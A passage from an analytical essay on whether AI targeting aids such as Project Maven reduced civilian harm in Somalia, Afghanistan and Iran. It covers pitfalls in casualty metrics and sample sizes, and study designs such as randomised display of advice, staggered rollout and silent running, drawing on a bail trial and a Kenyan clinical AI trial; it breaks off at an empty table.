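Starting the comparison in July 2017 helps the case that Maven was not to blame, because a surge began that month. Maven cannot have started the surge, though the surge might have faded without the software, as earlier ones had elsewhere.

### How far a few incidents can move the result

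The number of deaths per strike depends heavily on three incidents. In September 2016 an American drone killed at least ten members of a friendly militia near Galkayo, whom US forces had mistaken for al-Shabaab. The strike took place under the older rules, and Airwars gives a range of zero to 12 civilian deaths because the dead may all have been militiamen. If the analyst uses the high end of every range, 16 civilians died in those 26 strikes and 24 in the next 38. That is about 0.6 deaths per strike in both periods, so the apparent jump in 2017 disappears. The Galkayo strike was a misidentification whichever number is right, so a count of civilian deaths may leave out the kind of mistake that software like Maven should prevent.

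The other two incidents came after Maven arrived, and each reportedly killed at least ten civilians. One was near Basra, a village in Lower Shabelle, in August 2018, and Airwars's only source for it is an investigation by the reporter Amanda Sperber. The other was at Tuwaareey in February 2019. Airwars grades both as contested. The total of 79 very probably includes them, because the earlier total also includes contested deaths. Without these two incidents there would be 59 deaths in 151 strikes, or 0.39 per strike, the same as before Maven. Removing the two worst incidents from only one period makes the comparison unfair, and the deaths may well be real. But because the rise depends on two incidents, it is weak evidence of a lasting change.

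Researchers also looked harder for victims in the later years. Amnesty International's investigation covered strikes from April 2017 to the end of 2018, so it missed the first 16 months of the baseline. Sperber found deaths from July 2017 onwards that nobody had reported at the time. For 2018, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Somalia* timeline lists between two and eight civilians killed in 45 air strikes, whereas Airwars' entries for air strikes that year total at least 35 deaths by mid-October. More than half of those 35 come from investigations by Amnesty and Sperber. Some of the difference between 2016 and the later years, perhaps a good deal of it, may therefore reflect how thoroughly deaths were investigated.

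### What else changed in 2017

The looser rules are the most obvious rival explanation for the rise in deaths. Under President Obama, a strike in Somalia required near certainty that it would not harm civilians and approval through an elaborate White House process. In March 2017 Trump declared parts of the country an "area of active hostilities". Brian Castner of Amnesty told Democracy Now!'s *The Hidden US Air War* that this lowered the standard to reasonable certainty. Commanders could also order strikes without asking the White House.

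Officers disagreed about how much the change mattered. General Thomas Waldhauser, who led Africa Command at the time, said in April 2017 that he would keep the near-certainty standard even though he no longer had to. Bolduc told The Intercept that the burden of proof "changed dramatically" and that the command carried out strikes it would not have made before. He left his post just before the surge began, so he may know less about the later strikes than about the new rules. Waldhauser had a reason to reassure the public. The number of strikes fits Bolduc's account better, although the delay until July suggests the rules were not the only cause of the increase.

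Other changes overlapped with Maven. In November 2017 US forces began bombing a local branch of Islamic State as well as al-Shabaab. Of the 29 strikes the Bureau had counted that year by mid-November, ten came after the Mogadishu truck bomb, and Somali officials linked the increase to that attack. Shabibi adds that the military relied more on private contractors. A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effects of these changes from the effect of the software.

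The Pentagon also has not disclosed which of the 153 strikes Maven influenced. The fewer there were, the harder it is to blame Maven for the whole increase. Suppose that strikes planned without Maven still harmed civilians at the old rate of 14 percent. If Maven influenced a third of the strikes, about a third of those would have had to harm civilians to bring the total number of strikes that did so to 31. If it influenced only a tenth, more than three quarters of those would have had to harm civilians, which is hard to believe.

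An equally simple explanation favours the software. If the looser rules had raised the rate to 24 percent, and Maven had then halved it in the one-third of strikes where crews used it, the total would again be about 31. The published figures don't show which explanation is right.

### What the Somalia figures rule out

In Somalia, the number of deaths and the share of strikes with reported harm both rose after the AI arrived, so an advocate cannot cite it as a place where recorded harm fell. Given the interval for the share, the recorded rate is also unlikely to have fallen by much more than a quarter from one period to the next. Palantir answered Shabibi's questions by calling its technology critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", according to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026). That answer includes no figure to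 compare with Airwars' count. Maven may still have prevented harm that the looser rules would otherwise have caused, but an advocate would need evidence from outside this comparison to show it.

Critics can say that civilian deaths rose after Maven arrived, as the headline of Shabibi's article does, but not that Maven caused the rise. The timing of the surge counts against blaming Maven for most of the extra strikes. Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed and that working out the role of AI from a large enough sample is close to impossible. The investigation's finding of "no evidence" that Maven reduced harm is also correct, but a comparison this small would usually miss a moderate benefit. If Maven had cut the share of harmful strikes from 14 to 10 percent, an analyst would have had only about a one-in-eight chance of detecting the change with this many strikes.

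The result also applies to an early version of the software. Engineers first trained Maven's models on thousands of hours of drone video from Somalia, and Colin Carroll, who led the work of integrating them into operations, told Manson that the country was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars. If crews in Somalia stopped using the software, as some early users did, it could have had little effect on harm there, good or bad.

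Repeating the analysis with today's Maven would be difficult. DeCamp (2026), in *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia*, counts 106 strikes that Africa Command has acknowledged in Somalia so far this year. At that rate, it would take more than five years to reach the 600 strikes needed for a clear answer. The command also stopped publishing its estimates of casualties and possible civilian harm in 2025.

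### Drones and crewed aircraft in Afghanistan

A stronger comparison, from an earlier war, contradicted officials' belief that drones were less likely than conventional aircraft to kill civilians. A drone can circle for hours while its crew watches the target and waits for bystanders to leave. In May 2013 President Obama said that conventional airpower and missiles were "far less precise than drones" and likely to kill more civilians, according to Daily Kos' *Drone strikes more deadly to civilians than fighter jets by a magnitude*, which reprints a Guardian report.

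The following month the US military published the summary of a study by Larry Lewis, who later co-wrote CNA's case for using AI to protect civilians. Lewis used classified data on air strikes in Afghanistan from mid-2010 to mid-2011. Geographical Imaginations' *Drones and civilian casualties in Afghanistan* (2013) quotes the summary's two main results. A drone strike was "an order of magnitude more likely" to cause civilian casualties per engagement than a strike by a crewed aircraft. When strikes did cause civilian casualties, the number per incident was about the same for both.

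Some news reports turned this into a claim that drones had caused ten times as many civilian casualties. But the total also depends on how many strikes each type of aircraft carried out. Drones carried out about one in five air strikes in Afghanistan in 2012, according to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Who is dying in Afghanistan's 1,000-plus drone strikes* (2014). If 1,000 strikes were divided in that proportion, and 10 percent of the 200 drone strikes and 1 percent of the 800 others caused harm, drones would account for 20 harmful strikes, two and a half times the eight by crewed aircraft.

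Lewis's baseline was much better than the one available for Somalia, because both kinds of aircraft flew in the same war and year, and the same military kept the records. Kelly notes in *Drones Far Deadlier to Civilians Than Conventional Aircraft* that General David Petraeus eased the restrictions on air strikes during that period. If Lewis had compared one year with the next, that change could have looked like an effect of drones. But it applied to both groups in Lewis's study, so it can explain the gap only if it affected drone crews much more than other pilots.

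Differences in detection are also unlikely to explain a gap this large. A drone that stays overhead may film casualties that a departing jet misses, but this would explain the whole gap only if the military detected harm from drone strikes at ten times the rate for other strikes. False reports could add to the gap, but they would have to be far more common for drone strikes than for other strikes.

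Drones and jets may still have flown different kinds of missions. If commanders mostly sent drones after individuals in villages and jets to support soldiers in open country, part of the gap came from the targets. Drone use was also growing quickly, so drone crews may have had less experience. Lewis did not conclude that drones are inherently more dangerous. According to Just Security, a later CNA report used the tenfold figure to argue that an aircraft's characteristics alone do not determine how many civilians it harms.

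The public summary gives no count of strikes or casualties, so outsiders cannot calculate a margin of error or compare similar missions. Geographical Imaginations' *Playing a blinder* highlights the distinction between an incident and an engagement, and the result depends on it. If a jet's three attacks in one battle counted as three engagements, while a drone's single missile counted as one, the jet would look safer per engagement than per battle.

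Obama's claim and Lewis's finding could both be true if they used different baselines. Obama was defending drones as an alternative to conventional bombing, including in countries where the United States was not openly at war, and a jet sent to Pakistan might have done worse than a jet in Afghanistan. But Lewis also reviewed public reports of drone strikes in Pakistan and concluded that the strikes were less "surgical" than officials had said. The military already had the Afghan data when Obama spoke.

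## A lower error rate can still mean more deaths

The rates Lewis compared in Afghanistan measure how often a strike harmed civilians, but the total harm also depends on the number of strikes. Suppose a force carries out 100 strikes without an AI decision aid, and 10 percent harm civilians. With the aid, the rate falls to 5 percent, but the force carries out 300 strikes, so the number that harm civilians rises from 10 to 15.

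change in harmful strikes = change in the rate × change in the number of strikes

In this example, the rate halves and the number of strikes triples, so total deaths rise by 50 percent (0.5 × 3 = 1.5). An aid that halves the rate reduces deaths only if the number of strikes less than doubles. If strikes increase tenfold, the rate has to fall by more than 90 percent for deaths to fall.

Whether the aid caused the five additional harmful strikes depends on how many strikes the force would have carried out without it. If the force would have stopped at 100, the aid added five harmful strikes. If it would have carried out all 300 by hand, about 30 would have been harmful, and the aid prevented about 15. The dispute about total harm is therefore largely about whether AI caused the increase in strikes.

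### How much AI has raised the pace

The best-known evidence comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), which describes how a team of about 20 people matched a 2,000-strong cell from the Iraq war. The study is based on interviews with the soldiers and developers and a visit to one of their exercises. The soldiers worked through simulations and then fired live rounds at practice targets, and their general judged the project by how efficiently they did this. The exercises show that a small staff can process many targets, but no civilians were at risk in them.

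Army leaders told Probasco's team that they hoped to make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions not to strike. According to Airwars, Vice Admiral Whitworth said by 2025 that Maven could already do this. At that rate, a team of 20 would have 72 seconds for each decision, assuming that only one person works on each. An unnamed official quoted by CSIS credits language models with a fivefold gain in speed, on top of the tenfold gain from computer vision.

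In Iran, the number of targets fell from more than 1,000 on the first day to between 300 and 500 a day after the tenth day, according to CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*. By 6 April the total had passed 13,000, according to CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026). That is an average of about 340 a day. Craig Jones of Newcastle University, who studies military lawyers, told Fortune (2026) that strikes of this speed and volume would have been "impossible, or almost impossible" without AI.

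AI probably raised the pace, but nobody has shown by how much. On the first day, planners worked from a target list that Central Command had built over years. Later the pace also depended on aircraft maintenance, crew fatigue, the supply of costly missiles and the state of Iran's air defences. The US military put the firepower of the first 24 hours at roughly double that of the same period in 2003. Firepower is a different measure from the number of targets, but a doubling is much smaller than the tenfold increase that people credit to Maven. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how Maven had performed in the war.

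Maven seems to have played some part in almost all of the strikes, which a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus numbers at 13,500. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* quotes Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, as saying that the campaign used Maven for missions "across the entire battle space, 13,000 targets in 38 days". Neither account specifies Maven's role in each strike, which could have been anything from finding the target to displaying it on a map.

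If nearly every strike used Maven, the campaign has no comparable group of unaided strikes. Even if 2 percent of the 13,500 strikes did not use it, those 270 would probably be unusual, such as emergency strikes to protect troops under fire. An analyst would have to compare the campaign with an earlier war, which had different targets, rules and investigators.

### Deaths per strike, per target, per fighter and per day

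People who compare campaigns of different sizes usually divide the deaths by another quantity, and the choice of quantity can reverse the result. Suppose each harmful strike in the opening example kills four civilians, so 40 die without the aid and 60 die with it. Both campaigns last 30 days. Without the aid, the 100 strikes hit 100 targets and kill 50 fighters. With the aid, the 300 strikes kill 60 fighters but hit only 150 targets, because crews often bomb the same place twice.

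| Civilian deaths per | Without the aid | With the aid | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Target | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Fighter killed | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| Day | 1.33 | 2.00 | 1.50 |

A force can lower its deaths per strike by bombing many empty trenches, or by counting one attack as several strikes. Counting deaths per target stops repeat strikes on the same place from lowering the rate, but planners can still list one army base as a dozen targets. In the first days of the 2026 war, Israel announced 2,500 strikes and more than 5,000 bombs, so its deaths per bomb would be at most half its deaths per strike.

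Civilian deaths per fighter killed comes closest to comparing the harm with a military result. It is also the easiest measure to distort, because counting a dead civilian as a fighter lowers the civilian count and raises the fighter count. If the force in the example relabels ten of its 60 civilian victims as fighters, its ratio drops from 1.00 to 0.71. The measure also leaves out military results that kill no fighters, such as destroying a radar station with nobody in it.

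Deaths per day describes the danger to people living in a war zone, but it makes long, slow wars look better. A campaign that kills one civilian a day for three months kills 90 people, more than the 60 killed by a campaign that kills two a day for a month.

Real campaigns switch rank in the same way. Airwars' *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026) compiled the number of targets that armed forces announced and the number of recorded civilian deaths. The rates below are calculated from those figures, except that the Yemen row uses Airwars' later count of 224 deaths instead of 258.

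| Campaign | Targets | Civilians killed, at least | Deaths per 100 targets | Deaths per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel in Lebanon, first day of the September 2024 escalation | 1,600 | 271 | 17 | 271 |
| Israel in Iran, 12 days in June 2025 | 900 | 200 | 22 | 17 |
| United States in Yemen, 52 days in 2025 | 1,000 | 224 | 22 | 4 |
| United States and Israel in Iran, first four days of the 2026 war | 4,000 | 1,100 | 28 | 275 |

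The day in Lebanon had the fewest deaths per target but about 60 times as many deaths per day as Yemen. Part of that difference arises because the Lebanon figure covers one very intense day, while the Yemen figure is an average over seven weeks. The death count in the last row comes from HRANA, an Iranian human rights group, and the number of Israeli targets is an estimate. An advocate or a critic could easily find a measure here that supports their case, but the figures can't show what effect AI had, because the places, weapons and rules all differed.

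None of these measures shows whether the additional strikes were worth making. A force normally hits its most important targets first, so a faster campaign reaches the less important ones sooner. +972 Magazine found that, before October 2023, the Israeli air force ran out of targets of military value when it attacked 100 to 200 a day. According to O'Connor, Admiral Cooper had reportedly told Washington by July that his command had used up most of its list of targets in Iran.

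Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, warned in CFR's *AI, Drones, and the Iran War* that strong pressure to find more targets could lead officers to rubber-stamp them. If that happens, the harm rate for the last few thousand strikes could be much higher than the campaign's average.

### Whether more strikes can shorten a war

Advocates can reply that total deaths matter more than deaths per day. If AI helps a force destroy real military targets quickly, the war may end sooner and kill fewer people overall, even though the first weeks are worse. The Pentagon news article *Epic Fury quelled for now, objectives accomplished, U.S. forces remain ready* (Lopez, 2026) reported that American forces had met all of President Trump's goals in Iran in under 40 days and that Iran had agreed to a ceasefire.

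The best evidence for this reply is the drop in Iran's own attacks. The Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, calculates that Iranian launches fell by about 90 percent within the first 100 hours and mostly stayed low. Iranian missiles and drones were hitting cities and energy plants in Israel and the Gulf, so destroying launchers early could have saved civilians there. A count of only the people killed by American bombs would leave out any civilians saved this way.

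CSIS also found a steep fall in launches, but suggests that Iran may have been saving its remaining missiles as well as losing them. Attacks on Saudi Arabia increased after the first week. An analyst must also estimate how many lives the prevented launches would have taken before comparing them with the deaths in Iran. Some Gulf states reported intercepting 80 to 90 percent of what Iran fired. If strikes prevented 1,000 launches and defences would have stopped 85 percent of them, 150 would have got through, and the analyst would still need to know how many people each was likely to kill.

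The reply also requires an estimate of how long the war would have lasted without the aid. Suppose a fast campaign kills 50 civilians a day and ends after 38 days, killing 1,900 in total. A slower campaign that killed 20 a day would have to last more than 95 days to kill more. An advocate would need evidence for both the slower campaign's daily death toll and its length, and the daily figure should include civilians on every side.

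Even then, the strikes that ended the war would have to be ones that could not have happened without the aid. If Iran gave in because it lost its air defences in the first two days, thousands of later strikes may have added deaths without shortening the war. Records or testimony from Iranian leaders could show which losses led them to accept the ceasefire. Launch data by region could show whether Iranian attacks declined soonest where American strikes had destroyed launchers.

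Iran is also a poor example of a short war. O'Connor reported that Iran was still attacking US forces and oil tankers in late November. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former State Department official, told him that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. The war might have lasted even longer without AI, so this doesn't refute the reply, but its defenders can no longer cite Iran as a war that ended in 40 days.

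### How two strikes can decide the result

Civilian deaths are hard to average because a few strikes cause most of them. Of the 153 deaths that the United States has accepted from its 2025 campaign in Yemen, 148 came from two attacks, on Ras Isa and on a detention centre in Saada. The campaign included more than 1,000 strikes, so these deaths averaged about 15 per 100 strikes. Without those two attacks, the average would have been 0.5 per 100 strikes.

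Suppose an analyst had labelled each strike in Yemen "aided" or "unaided" by tossing a coin. The two deadliest attacks would get the same label half the time. One group would then have at least 148 deaths and the other at most five. An aid that did nothing could appear to have prevented nearly all the deaths or to have multiplied them by about 30.

Counting harmful strikes instead of deaths makes the result much steadier, because Ras Isa then counts once, the same as a strike that injured one person. But it hides the strikes that matter most. If an aid prevented ten strikes that each harmed a few people and caused one as deadly as Ras Isa, the number of harmful strikes would fall by nine, but many more people would die. Analysts should therefore report both figures, and investigators should examine each mass-casualty strike to find out what the aid contributed.

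### How many strikes a test would need

Even a count of harmful strikes requires a large sample. Suppose an aid reduces the share of strikes that harm civilians from 20 to 15 percent, which is a quarter fewer harmful strikes. Researchers usually want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect (80 percent power) and only a 5 percent chance of announcing one when there is none (the 5 percent level). If p₁ is the recorded share without the aid and p₂ the share with it, then:

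strikes needed in each group ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The factor of 7.85 comes from the chosen power and significance level. With rates of 0.20 and 0.15, the required sample size is about 900 strikes in each group. Shabibi's Somalia comparison had far fewer.

Undercounting raises the number needed, even when it is equal in both groups and so leaves the rate ratio correct:

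| Share of harmful strikes that investigators detect | Recorded rates | Strikes needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| All | 20% and 15% | About 900 |
| Half | 10% and 7.5% | About 2,000 |
| One in ten | 2% and 1.5% | About 10,800 |

A test based on deaths would need far more strikes. If deaths were as concentrated as the accepted ones in Yemen, detecting a 25% fall in deaths per strike would take roughly 100,000 strikes in each group. Few air campaigns are that large, so the death toll alone usually can't show whether an aid has reduced deaths per strike by that much.

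These calculations also assume that each strike goes right or wrong independently of the others. That is doubtful when planners take many targets from the same database or use the same software, because one old entry or faulty program can cause errors throughout a batch. Feldstein similarly warns that design flaws in such systems can easily cause outsized problems. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the required sample size by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of strikes in a batch and r is the correlation between their outcomes, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). With batches of 20 and a correlation of only 0.05, the required sample rises from 900 strikes per group to about 1,750.

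## Study designs that compare decisions with and without the aid

Even a force with thousands of strikes on record knows only what followed the strikes it carried out. If an officer rejects a target, nobody learns whether bombing it would have killed civilians or, if an AI decision aid had recommended it, whether the advice was good.

Lakkaraju and colleagues gave this problem its name in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). Their example was bail, where the judge must release a defendant for the court to find out whether that person would fail to return. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), doctors have long known a similar problem as verification bias. If only patients who seem ill get the definitive examination, researchers can't tell how many sick people a quicker test has missed.

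D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls encountering the problem at a company that made small loans. Repayment data showed who was right when the software would have refused a loan that a human officer had approved, but there were no such data when it would have approved a loan that the officer had refused. Similarly, investigators can inspect the site of a strike that software would have warned against, but there is no bombed site to inspect when officers refused a strike that the software recommended. Past strikes can therefore test an aid's warnings much better than its proposals.

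Analysts sometimes estimate the missing outcomes by assuming that refused cases would have turned out like similar cases that went ahead. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that this fails when people always refuse a certain kind of case. If no officer ever approves a strike beside a hospital, the record contains no outcomes for such strikes. The assumption also fails when the person deciding knows more than the file contains. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) raises this problem about judges. Similarly, an officer may refuse a target after remembering that the street has a market on Thursdays. Striking the refused targets would then be more dangerous to civilians than striking approved ones that look identical on file.

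Refused strikes are easier to study than refused loans in one respect, because investigators can often establish later whether the software identified the target correctly. If nobody bombs a school, for example, they can still find out that it was a school. But they can't observe how many bystanders the bomb would have killed.

### What randomising the advice reveals

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) presents a study design in which software produces a recommendation for every case, but the person in charge sees it only in cases chosen at random. That person still makes every decision. Researchers can then compare decisions made by a person alone, a person with AI, and AI alone.

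In an invented example, officers consider 2,000 proposed targets. They see the software's advice on 1,000 chosen at random and decide the other 1,000 without it.

| | Advice hidden | Advice shown | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Struck, civilians harmed | 80 | 50 | −30 |
| Struck, no civilians harmed | 720 | 710 | −10 |
| Not struck, but a strike would have harmed civilians | Unknown | Unknown | +30 |
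| Not struck, and a strike would have harmed nobody | Unknown | Unknown | +10 |

The officers refused 200 targets without the advice and 240 with it, and nobody knows how many of those refusals were needless. But because chance formed the two groups, each should contain about the same number of targets that could be struck without harming civilians. If officers struck ten fewer of these when they saw the advice, they must have needlessly refused ten more. The change is therefore known although neither total is:

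change in needless refusals = −(change in harmless strikes)

Whether the advice helped depends on how bad a needless refusal is compared with a harmful strike. If *w* is that relative cost, then:

change in total cost = change in harmful strikes + *w* × change in needless refusals

Here the result is −30 + 10*w*, so the advice is an improvement unless a needless refusal is at least three times as bad as a strike that harms civilians. A commander and a human rights group can choose different values of *w* and still use the same trial.

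Harm needs to be counted per proposed target because an aid can change the number of strikes carried out. If an aid led officers to refuse 300 harmless strikes but prevented none of the 80 harmful ones, total strikes would fall from 800 to 500. The share of strikes that caused harm would then rise from 10 to 16 percent, even though no more people had died.

The trial can give only a range for AI alone, because the software never acts without a person. Suppose that in the group with hidden advice, the software would have refused 100 of the 800 targets that officers struck, and 40 of those 100 strikes harmed civilians. The software would have been right about 40 and wrong about 60, making 20 more errors than the officers. Suppose it would also have struck 60 of the 200 targets they refused. That would add 60 errors if all 60 strikes would have harmed civilians, or avoid 60 of the officers'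 errors if none would have. With both kinds of error weighted equally, AI alone could make from 40 fewer errors than the officers to 80 more. Ben-Michael and colleagues show how to narrow such a range by using both groups in the trial. The range is also narrower when people and software mostly agree.

These results depend on the assumption that the advice affects the outcome only through the decision. In a court, defendants must not know whether the judge saw a score. In a strike, the assumption fails if the software also chooses the bomb or the time of the attack. Researchers could then still compare harmful strikes per 1,000 proposed targets, but they could no longer work out how many refusals were needless. Investigators at each site must also be equally good at finding harm whether or not the aid was used.

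Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge another limitation, which is more serious in war than in court. Their method scores a decision by what would happen if the defendant were released or, in this case, if the bomb were dropped, and leaves out what would happen otherwise. An officer who spares a rocket launcher because a family lives next door has decided correctly by this measure, even if the launcher then kills a family in another town.

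### The trial with judges in Dane County

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. After an arrest, a judge decides whether to release the person on a signature or to demand a cash deposit. A tool called the Public Safety Assessment uses the person's age and criminal history to score the risk that they will miss court or commit a new crime. A formula then turns the scores into a recommendation. The judge saw the scores and the recommendation in a random half of hearings.

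The published analysis covers 1,891 first arrests, around 40 percent of the cases in the trial. The judge's decision matched the recommendation about 70 percent of the time when it was hidden and 75.5 percent of the time when it was shown. So the recommendation had some influence on the judge, but the share of wrong decisions did not change significantly.

The tool alone would probably have done worse than the judge. The trial could give only a range for this comparison, but it was narrow enough to show that the tool would have demanded cash from more people who would not have committed a new crime. The judge was the better choice if a needless demand for cash is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release that leads to a new crime. Below that ratio, the data did not favour either. Llama 3, a language model that newer ones have long since surpassed, was also harsher than the judge when the researchers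 gave it the same facts about each person.

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reported on the whole trial, which ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019 with two years of follow-up. Decisions moved modestly towards the tool's advice. Among people with the second-highest score for new crime, 45 percent got a signature release when the court had the tool, compared with 58 percent when it did not. But across all scores, 28 percent of people whose hearings used the tool went on to commit a new crime, compared with 27 percent of the others, a difference that chance could easily produce. Missed court dates and days in jail did not differ significantly either.

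Griffin and colleagues tentatively suggest two reasons. The scores did not separate risky people from safe ones very well. They also estimate that bail would change the behaviour of only about 5 percent of the people arrested, so even perfect advice could not have achieved much. The second reason does not apply in war, since cancelling a strike always spares the people it would have killed, but weak scores are just as possible in a targeting aid. Dane County would have looked like a success in a study that measured only how often officers followed the aid.

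### Hiding advice during a war

Randomising the display gives the best evidence about real strikes. New rules of engagement or a change in the enemy's tactics would affect both groups of targets equally, which was not true of the comparison in Somalia. The 2026 campaign in Iran hit more than 13,000 targets, enough for such a trial. A trial on 4,000 of them could have detected a fall in harmful strikes from 20 to 15 percent if investigators had found half of the harmful strikes.

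Such a trial would not show whether the aid increases the number of strikes, because both groups consist of targets that somebody has already proposed. It also assumes that advice on one target doesn't affect decisions about the next. An officer who has seen twenty warnings about mosques may start checking for them unprompted, which would make the two groups more alike and hide some of the aid's benefit.

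Many people would find the trial repugnant. Suppose the software recognises a clinic, the target is randomly assigned to the group whose advice is hidden, and an officer who never saw the warning bombs it. The force would have withheld information that could have saved the patients, for the sake of a study. Unlike patients in a medical trial, who normally sign a consent form, the people in the clinic would not have been asked to take part. International humanitarian law is also a serious obstacle, because it requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and reading a warning the software has already produced is clearly feasible.

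A defender of the trial can answer that nobody knows whether hiding the aid's advice causes deaths or prevents them until somebody tests it. A force that gives everyone an untested aid is also experimenting on people who have not agreed to it, and it will learn much less. This answer is good for software that proposes new targets, because the comparison group only misses some suggestions, but poor for warnings about protected sites. Officers can usually check a false warning in a few minutes, while a missing warning can lead to a strike that kills a school full of children.

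For these warnings, a force could randomise the order in which units receive the software. Some units will have to wait anyway while the force installs it and trains people, so choosing them by lottery doesn't require switching off warnings that officers would otherwise have had. This justification holds only while the delay is unavoidable. If the force could turn the warnings on everywhere immediately, making half the units wait six months would be no better than hiding the advice. An independent board would also need the power to end the wait early if the first units were clearly harming fewer civilians.

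In another design, officers record a decision before they see the warning, then see the warning before anyone fires. Every officer still gets the warning, and researchers can use the log to count how many decisions it changed. But officers who know a check is coming may be less careful the first time, which would make the software look more useful than it is.

### Introducing the aid one unit at a time

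Staggered introduction can provide evidence almost as good as a randomised display. Suppose unit A gets the aid in July and unit B has to wait until January. In the first half of the year, 20 percent of A's strikes and 18 percent of B's harm civilians. In the second half, the figures are 14 and 16 percent. A's rate fell by six points, but B's fell by two without the aid, so the estimated effect is a fall of four points:

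(14 − 20) − (16 − 18) = −4

The calculation assumes that A's rate would also have fallen by two points without the aid. That assumption is doubtful if commanders gave the aid first to their most careful unit, or to the one in the heaviest fighting. A lottery makes it much more plausible if there are enough units for their differences to even out. Ben-Michael and colleagues note in their 2024 preprint that researchers have used staggered roll-outs to study algorithms before, although without control over who went first.

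A staggered rollout, in which some units get the aid while others wait, is probably the best design a force could realistically use for strikes. It compares whole ways of working, including any increase in pace, because units with the aid are free to strike more often. The force can therefore report total harm as well as harm per strike. Units with the aid must not pass targets to units still waiting for it, and auditors have to visit a random sample of strike sites from both groups.

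The main weakness of staggered introduction is the small number of units, because strikes by the same unit tend to have similar outcomes. The design also can't test software that every unit already has. A force that uses Maven everywhere could still test a new warning feature this way, and an ally buying its first targeting aid could test the whole system.

### Running the aid silently

In silent running, the aid works on live cases and logs its advice, but the people making decisions don't see it. Investigators later compare the log with what happened. Suppose a force carries out 1,000 strikes, 100 of which harm civilians, and the aid logs warnings against 150 of the 1,000. If 40 of those 150 strikes harmed civilians, the aid flagged 40 percent of the harmful strikes and raised 110 false alarms.

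These warnings could have prevented at most forty, and only if officers had obeyed every one. The log can't show how many they would have obeyed, or whether 110 false alarms would have led them to ignore the rest. Selective labels remain a problem for targets that the software proposed but nobody struck, although investigators can check what each building was.

Silent running suits a force that has not yet bought an aid, because no untested advice reaches anyone. If 40 of 100 is too few to justify the price, the force learns this before buying the aid. But silent running raises the same ethical problem as hiding advice at random, because the log may contain a correct warning about a hospital while officers are approving the strike. A separate officer could watch the log and stop any strike on a protected site, and the analyst would then count the stopped strike as one the crew had meant to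 carry out. Alternatively, the force could run the software on last year's cases, using only the data that existed before each strike.

### Reviewing past decisions blind

A force can also ask independent experts to read the files of past decisions and mark the errors, without telling them which decisions used the aid, so that their opinions of AI don't influence the marks. The experts can judge refusals as well as strikes, while visits to bombed sites provide evidence only about strikes. The review puts no civilians at risk, and a force could start immediately if it let outsiders with security clearance read the files.

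The method assumes that an expert can recognise an error from the file. At Minab, a reviewer with the same outdated database as the planners would have seen a naval base and found nothing wrong. Reviewers therefore need evidence that the planners did not have, such as newer images or interviews with residents. Somebody must also remove traces of the software from the files. Even then, a file that software helped to write may be tidier and more complete, which may lead reviewers to rate an equally bad decision more highly.

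Officers' choices about when to use the aid can bias the comparison even if the review is blind. If they used it mainly for easy targets, the files for those decisions will contain fewer errors whatever the software contributed. Reviewers can compare similar targets, but they can match them only on characteristics that the files record.

### Exercises with known truth

In an exercise, the organisers decide in advance which buildings are schools and which trucks carry refugees. They can randomly assign teams to work with or without the aid. They can also mark every decision, including refusals, which removes the problem of selective labels, and wrong decisions kill no one. The Army's exercises with Maven measured how efficiently a small staff handled targets, but organisers could have added simulated civilians and counted the mistakes.

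Exercises are especially useful for studying rare disasters. In a real campaign, only one target in a thousand may have a ten-year-old database entry, which is too few to study. An exercise can give one target in ten an entry that old and show whether the software leads teams to check the date or trust the entry.

Researchers who use exercises assume that people behave in them as they would in a war. Soldiers who expect trick questions may check more carefully than tired officers on the tenth day of a campaign. The organisers also choose which kinds of error can occur, and may leave out the one that matters. Of these designs, exercises therefore give the weakest evidence about harm in real operations, although they can give excellent evidence about why people accept bad advice.

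In medicine, results on test cases can be far from results in practice. Language models have matched or beaten clinicians on some written test cases, according to Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. Their study in Kenya tested whether patients do better when their clinician has such a model.

### AI advice in Nairobi clinics

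Penda Health runs a network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Its software, AI Consult, uses an OpenAI language model to read the notes a clinician types during a visit. The software shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for a minor concern and red for a critical one. The clinician can ignore it.

The first large study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), compared clinicians with and without the software over 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Independent physicians found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the software. OpenAI, which made the model, was a partner in the study and had an interest in the result.

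Agweyu and colleagues then ran a randomised trial at 16 of Penda's clinics, funded by the Gates Foundation. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical help but had no role in the trial's design or analysis. The researchers randomised 103 clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma and do much of the work of doctors in Kenya. Randomising patients would not have worked, because clinicians would still use what they had learned from the software when treating patients without it.

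The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed emergency or higher-level care, or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis. Research assistants phoned the patients on days 3 and 14, and two members of a panel of six family doctors then judged each reported event. Neither the assistants nor the doctors knew which patients had been treated with AI.

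| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
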